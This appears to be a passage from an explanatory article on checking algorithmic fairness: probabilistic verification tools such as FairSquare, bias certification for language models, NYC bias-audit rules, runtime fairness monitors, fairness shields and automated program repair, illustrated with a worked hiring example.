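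In the hiring example, majority applicants with a rank of 10 to 20 and 5 to 10 years of experience score between −15 and 0, a range that includes the cut-off of −5. Splitting this box at rank 15 settles the half with ranks of 15 or worse, because nobody in it can score above −5 with at most 10 years of experience. The other half needs more splits. Each step takes little computation, and a computer can process many boxes at once.

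On FairSquare's neural-network problems, the new algorithm took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare, and it solved four problems FairSquare could not finish in 15 minutes. It handled networks of up to 10,000 neurons with four input attributes. Network size hardly affected the running time, but Boetius and colleagues note that the larger networks were no better at the task and may have learned equally simple decision boundaries.

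The algorithm's main limit is the number of attributes. With ten neurons and seven attributes, it finished in under half an hour. With eight attributes, which allow 2.4 billion combinations, it did not finish within the hour allowed. Real application forms ask for far more than eight attributes. The guarantee also has a small gap because the algorithm, unlike FairSquare, does not account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

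Other researchers have varied the method. *BaB-prob* (2025) addresses probabilistic questions in general and splits on the values inside the network instead of on its inputs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also describes Justicia, a 2021 tool that turns group fairness into a satisfiability problem with random true-or-false variables and gives explicit error bounds.

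Much of the recent work drops the population model and certifies individual fairness instead. FairNNV, part of the verification toolkit in *NNV3* (2026), tries to prove, for one person in the Adult data at a time, that changing only the sensitive attribute would not change the decision. It succeeded for 87% to 89% of the people tested on two networks, labelled small and medium, taking under a second per person. When other attributes could also vary slightly, the success rate fell as the allowed variation grew. *NNV3* lists group fairness as future work.

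PyFair, the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), joins a network to a copy of itself and searches for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute but get different decisions. Such a pair proves the network is unfair, but failing to find one proves it is fair only if the search was exhaustive and the solver represented the network exactly. The worked example of such a fairness proof uses an artificially fair network.

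These tools solve an easier problem than FairSquare does. Boetius and colleagues object that a program can trivially meet this kind of requirement by never reading the sensitive attribute, as the hiring program does.

### Language models

For large language models, proof in the 2017 sense is out of reach for now. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) gives two reasons: the existing exact methods need access to the model's internals and do not scale, and there are so many possible prompts that some will always produce a biased answer. It therefore makes more sense to ask how often bias occurs. The later version of that work, *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives high-confidence bounds on the probability of an unbiased response to a random set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention.

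*Lumos* (2025), a system for writing such specifications, runs the test on pairs of prompts that are identical except for, say, the person's gender. It adds the same randomly chosen opening, worded to provoke bias, to both prompts. The language model answers each prompt, and a separate classifier judges whether the two answers differ in meaning. Repeating this many times gives the bound. The method resembles VeriFair's, and model size matters only because it affects how much computation is needed to run the model. But the guarantee is about the classifier's verdicts, so any mistakes in those verdicts affect it too. The distribution of prompts has also replaced the population model, and openings designed to provoke bias do not represent what ordinary users type.

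*COFT* (2026) intervenes while the model is generating text. It compares each prompt with a version that masks the sensitive attribute, and restricts the next word to choices that both versions support. This works on existing open-weight models without retraining. The guarantee is statistical and applies to one step of the text at a time, so it does not directly cover hiring rates. It also assumes that new prompts resemble the ones used for calibration.

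An employer who uses a language model to screen applicants could still check whether it is fair in the sense of the 2016 paper. VeriFair's method only requires running the model on randomly drawn applicants, and tens of thousands of runs, as in the sketch test, would be affordable. Building the population model would be harder, because it would have to generate whole CVs with realistic differences between groups, whereas the hiring example needed only three numbers per applicant.

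## Judging the verdict and acting on it

A proof of fairness holds only for the population model that someone supplied, and the 2017 experiments show how much the verdict can depend on that model. When Albarghouthi and colleagues treated all attributes as independent, FairSquare reached a verdict on eleven programs and proved them all fair. Under the plain Bayesian network, it proved six of the same eleven programs unfair.

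If the other attributes carry no information about a person's sex, a program that never reads sex must produce each result at the same rate for men and women. Assuming independence therefore rules out every proxy for sex. The five programs that stayed fair are not very encouraging either. The researchers had adjusted two of them by hand to favour women, and the other three classified only 65% to 71% of the training data correctly, compared with 79% to 82% for the six that failed.

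In the hiring example, a small error in the population model is enough to change the verdict. The program's fairness ratio is 0.48 because the model makes the protected group's college rank five places worse. The same program would pass the four-fifths rule if the gap were below about 1.7 places, and the 0.9 threshold if it were below about 0.8. If someone estimated the gap by surveying 100 people from each group, and ranks varied as much as they do in the model, chance alone would typically throw the estimate off by about 1.4 places.

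### Who would supply the model

If a government agency published a model built from census data, as Albarghouthi and colleagues imagined, firms could no longer choose a model that makes their programs look fair, such as one that treats attributes as independent. But an agency would struggle to build a model that fits each firm's program. The US census does not ask which college people attended, for example, and a program that scores video interviews would need a model of how people perform in them.

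Bastani and colleagues say that population models are easy to obtain by fitting a statistical model to data, but any faults in the data carry over to the model. If old or biased records showed a gap of half a place where the real gap was five, a verifier would correctly prove the hiring program fair for a population that differs from the real one.

Applicants are also not a random sample of the population. Suppose members of the protected group expect to be turned down and apply only when they have more experience. If they had five more years on average, this would offset the five-place gap in college rank, and the ratio among applicants would be about 1, while the ratio for the whole population would still be 0.48. There is a case for using either number, since the first describes the people the firm judged and the second accounts for people who were put off from applying.

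No regulator seems to have published a population model for this purpose by late 2026. Existing rules rely on audits of outcomes instead. A prominent example is New York City's Local Law 144, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as a national first. Employers who screen candidates with software the law covers must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The law took effect in January 2023, and the city planned to enforce it from that July (Mobley and Flanagan, *New York City set to enforce AI law*, 2023).

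Under the city's rules, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, usually using records of past applicants. In their 2016 paper, Albarghouthi and colleagues wanted to replace this kind of fairness ratio, which is calculated from a dataset. The rules also set no minimum ratio, so an employer doesn't have to prove that it meets one.

A good result can be misleading, too. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. This could happen, for example, if an audit pools different jobs. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 majority applicants for each of two jobs, and 70 of 100 minority applicants for one job but 30 of 100 for the other. The pooled ratio of minority to majority selection rates is 1, although the ratio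 for the second job is 0.6.

In December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency responsible for enforcement agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency generally.

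### Checking decisions as they are made

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky offered a way to do without a population model. Programmers often put assertions in their code, such as a statement that x must be positive, and the program stops if one turns out to be false. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky extended this idea to fairness. In their Python library, a programmer writes the condition directly above the decision-making function:

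```
@spec(pr(r|s) / pr(r|¬s) > 0.8)
def f(x, s):
    ...
```

Here r is the decision and s records whether the applicant belongs to a minority. Each time the function runs, the library updates its counts and works out how far the estimated rates could be from the true ones. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the margin of error ε for a rate estimated from n people, with a chance δ that the true rate lies outside it:

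$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose the hiring program has judged 3,200 majority applicants and 600 from the protected group, and hired them at the expected rates of 18.6% and 9.0%. With δ at 5% for each group, the margins are about 2.4 and 5.5 percentage points. The highest ratio these margins allow is roughly (9.0 + 5.5) / (18.6 − 2.4), or about 0.9. The monitor could therefore report a violation of the 0.9 threshold at around this point, with 90% confidence. The real library needs more data than this because it checks after every decision, which requires wider margins.

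An employer with 200 applications a year would need 19 years to reach even 3,800 applicants. By then, the program would have hired about 57 fewer people from the protected group than if it had hired them at the majority's rate. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky acknowledge that such numbers may seem large, but point out that a big corporation may receive thousands of applications a day. They also suggest that a developer watching the estimates could investigate before the evidence is conclusive.

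They tested the library on one of the income classifiers from the FairSquare experiments, using simulated people rather than real decisions. The condition required qualified women to receive the "high income" result at more than 0.9 times the rate for qualified men. The true ratio was about 0.7, and the library reported a violation after about 8,000 decisions, with at least 85% confidence. When they altered the classifier to favour men more, the ratio fell to about 0.6 and the library reported a violation after 3,800 decisions.

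They also tested individual fairness, counting two people as similar if their education differed by at most two levels. They allowed at most 5% of similar pairs to receive different results. The actual figure was about 45%, and the library detected the violation after about 5,000 decisions. For this kind of condition, the library has to store every decision and compare each new one with all the earlier ones. A round of comparisons took 0.015 seconds with 10,000 stored decisions and 0.6 seconds with a million.

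The guarantee assumes that applicants are independent draws from a population that stays the same. This assumption could fail if, for example, a lender's decisions change who can afford to apply later. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky suggest discarding older decisions as the population shifts, but this leaves less data. If the monitor kept only the latest 1,000 applicants, its margins would usually be too wide to flag the hiring program, even with a ratio of 0.48. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The monitor also uses only the program's actual decisions, so it cannot test what would have happened if an applicant's sex had been different.

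Later researchers have kept the idea and improved the tools. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) argues that proof in advance is often infeasible for realistic systems, and expresses fairness conditions in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. In September, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) added operators for conditional probabilities in *FairMon*, which shorten conditions like the fairness ratio. They present monitoring as a way to provide the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) mentions separate work by the same researchers on monitoring populations that change in response to decisions.

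### Overriding unfair decisions

Other tools change decisions instead of only reporting on them. A fairness shield sits between a classifier and the people it classifies. It receives each person's group, the recommended decision and the penalty for changing it, and overrides the classifier when necessary. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the method, explains that the shield plans ahead for a fixed number of decisions to find the changes with the lowest total penalty that keep the final result within the fairness limit.

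In the *Fairness Shields* (2024) experiments, shielded classifiers met the fairness limit in every fixed-length run. Over repeated periods, they met it in most runs but could miss it if too few people from one group appeared in a period. The loss of usefulness was usually small but grew as the limit became stricter. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) separates fairness along the way from fairness in the long run, so a shield can allow larger gaps early on. On three standard datasets, these shields intervened more often than shields that aimed only for the looser limit, and less often than those that aimed for the stricter one throughout.

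Shields can act without waiting long for statistical evidence, but they can treat individuals oddly. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI*, a classifier accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B over 1,000 decisions. One type of shield would then allow the classifier to accept 50% of group A and 72% of group B over the next 1,000, because the shield takes the first period into account. So an applicant's chances can depend on who applied earlier. Overriding a decision because of someone's group might also count as discrimination under US employment law.

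### Explaining an unfair verdict

An employer who receives a verdict of "unfair" will want to know what went wrong, but there is no counterexample to trace through the code, and FairSquare's list of boxes is little help. Drews left this kind of debugging for future work.

In small cases, one can look for the cause by changing the population model. For instance, removing the five-place gap from the hiring example brings the ratio to 1, which suggests that college rank is the cause. This would be harder with dozens of related attributes, since there might be many ways to remove the gap. Identifying a cause also doesn't determine what the employer should do about it.

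### Repairing the program

In *Repairing Decision-Making Programs Under Uncertainty* (2017), Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews moved from judging programs to repairing them. Their tool, DIGITS, looks for a program that satisfies the fairness condition while changing the decision for as small a share of the population as possible.

Albarghouthi illustrates the method with a program that hires anyone from a college ranked 1 to 10. Minorities make up 10% of the population. College ranks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, centred on 15 for minorities and on 10 for everyone else. DIGITS first replaces the program's two constants with blanks, so that it accepts ranks from "??" to "??". It then draws random applicants from the population model and goes through every way of dividing them into hires and rejections. For each division, an SMT solver looks for values for the blanks that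 produce those decisions.

Suppose the sample contains applicants from colleges ranked 12 and 17. To hire the first and reject the second, the solver might choose the range 0 to 15. To hire both, it might choose 5 to 17. If the next applicant's college is ranked 15, no range can accept 12 and 17 but reject 15, so DIGITS drops that combination of decisions and every larger combination that includes it. It checks whether each candidate program is fair and how far it is from the original, using quick sampling during the search and FairSquare for the final answer. Then it adds another applicant and continues.

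With 50 applicants there are about 10¹⁵ possible divisions, but a simple program can produce very few of them. If the only blank were an upper limit on college rank, the program could produce at most 51, because it would have to hire everyone up to some point in the ranking and nobody after it. Albarghouthi and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, DIGITS will very probably come close to the best repair. The guarantee requires that some programs near the best one meet the fairness condition with some margin.

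They tried DIGITS on three decision trees and three support vector machines that violated a 0.85 threshold for women's "high income" results. Most were unfair because they relied heavily on capital gains, which were closely related to sex in the data. DIGITS repaired all six within ten minutes, and the best repairs changed between 3% and 14% of decisions. Giving it more freedom often made the result worse. For one support vector machine, it changed 20% of decisions when it could adjust all five constants, but only 4% when it could adjust two, because the simpler search processed many more samples. A later version described by Drews skips divisions that are too far from the original program's decisions, and it found closer repairs on 10 of 18 problems. The programs were all small, at most 100 lines including the population model.

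### Why a repair must stay close to the original

The college-rank example shows what could happen if fairness were the only requirement. The threshold is 0.8, and the figures follow from the population model:

| Ranks accepted | Majority hired | Minority hired | Ratio | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 (original) | 31.6% | 22.8% | 0.72 | – |
| 1 to 15 | 50.7% | 41.9% | 0.83 | 19% |
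| 10 to 15 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 69% |

Accepting ranks 10 to 15 gives a perfect ratio, but it turns away everyone from the nine best colleges. Hiring everyone is equally fair by this measure. Of the three changes, only widening the range to 15 looks like a sensible correction, and the requirement to stay close to the original is what favours it. (Stopping at 14 would be closer still, with a ratio just above 0.8.)

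Whether the repair works also depends on the population model. Albarghouthi gives the original ratio as about 0.6, not 0.72. The difference probably comes from the bell curves, which give about 18% of the majority an impossible college rank below 1. The program rejects these people, which makes the majority's hiring rate too low. If the model included only ranks of 1 and above, the original ratio would be 0.64 and the repaired program's would be 0.73. The repair would fail, and the employer would have to accept ranks up to about 19 to pass.

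The main hiring example has a similar problem. The version that multiplies experience by five satisfies the fairness condition, but it hires so many more people that it reverses the original decision for roughly 69% of applicants. A program that ignored college rank and hired anyone with more than about 14.8 years of experience would be much closer to the original. It would have a ratio of 1 and hire the same share of applicants as the original, 17%, while changing only about 21% of decisions. Both programs satisfy the fairness condition, so the task must also include closeness to the original to distinguish between them.

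Closeness also has limits. It counts every changed decision equally, whether someone gains or loses a job, and it relies on the original program being mostly right. It also doesn't keep the number of hires fixed. Even the sensible repair in the college-rank example raises hiring from 31% of applicants to 50%.
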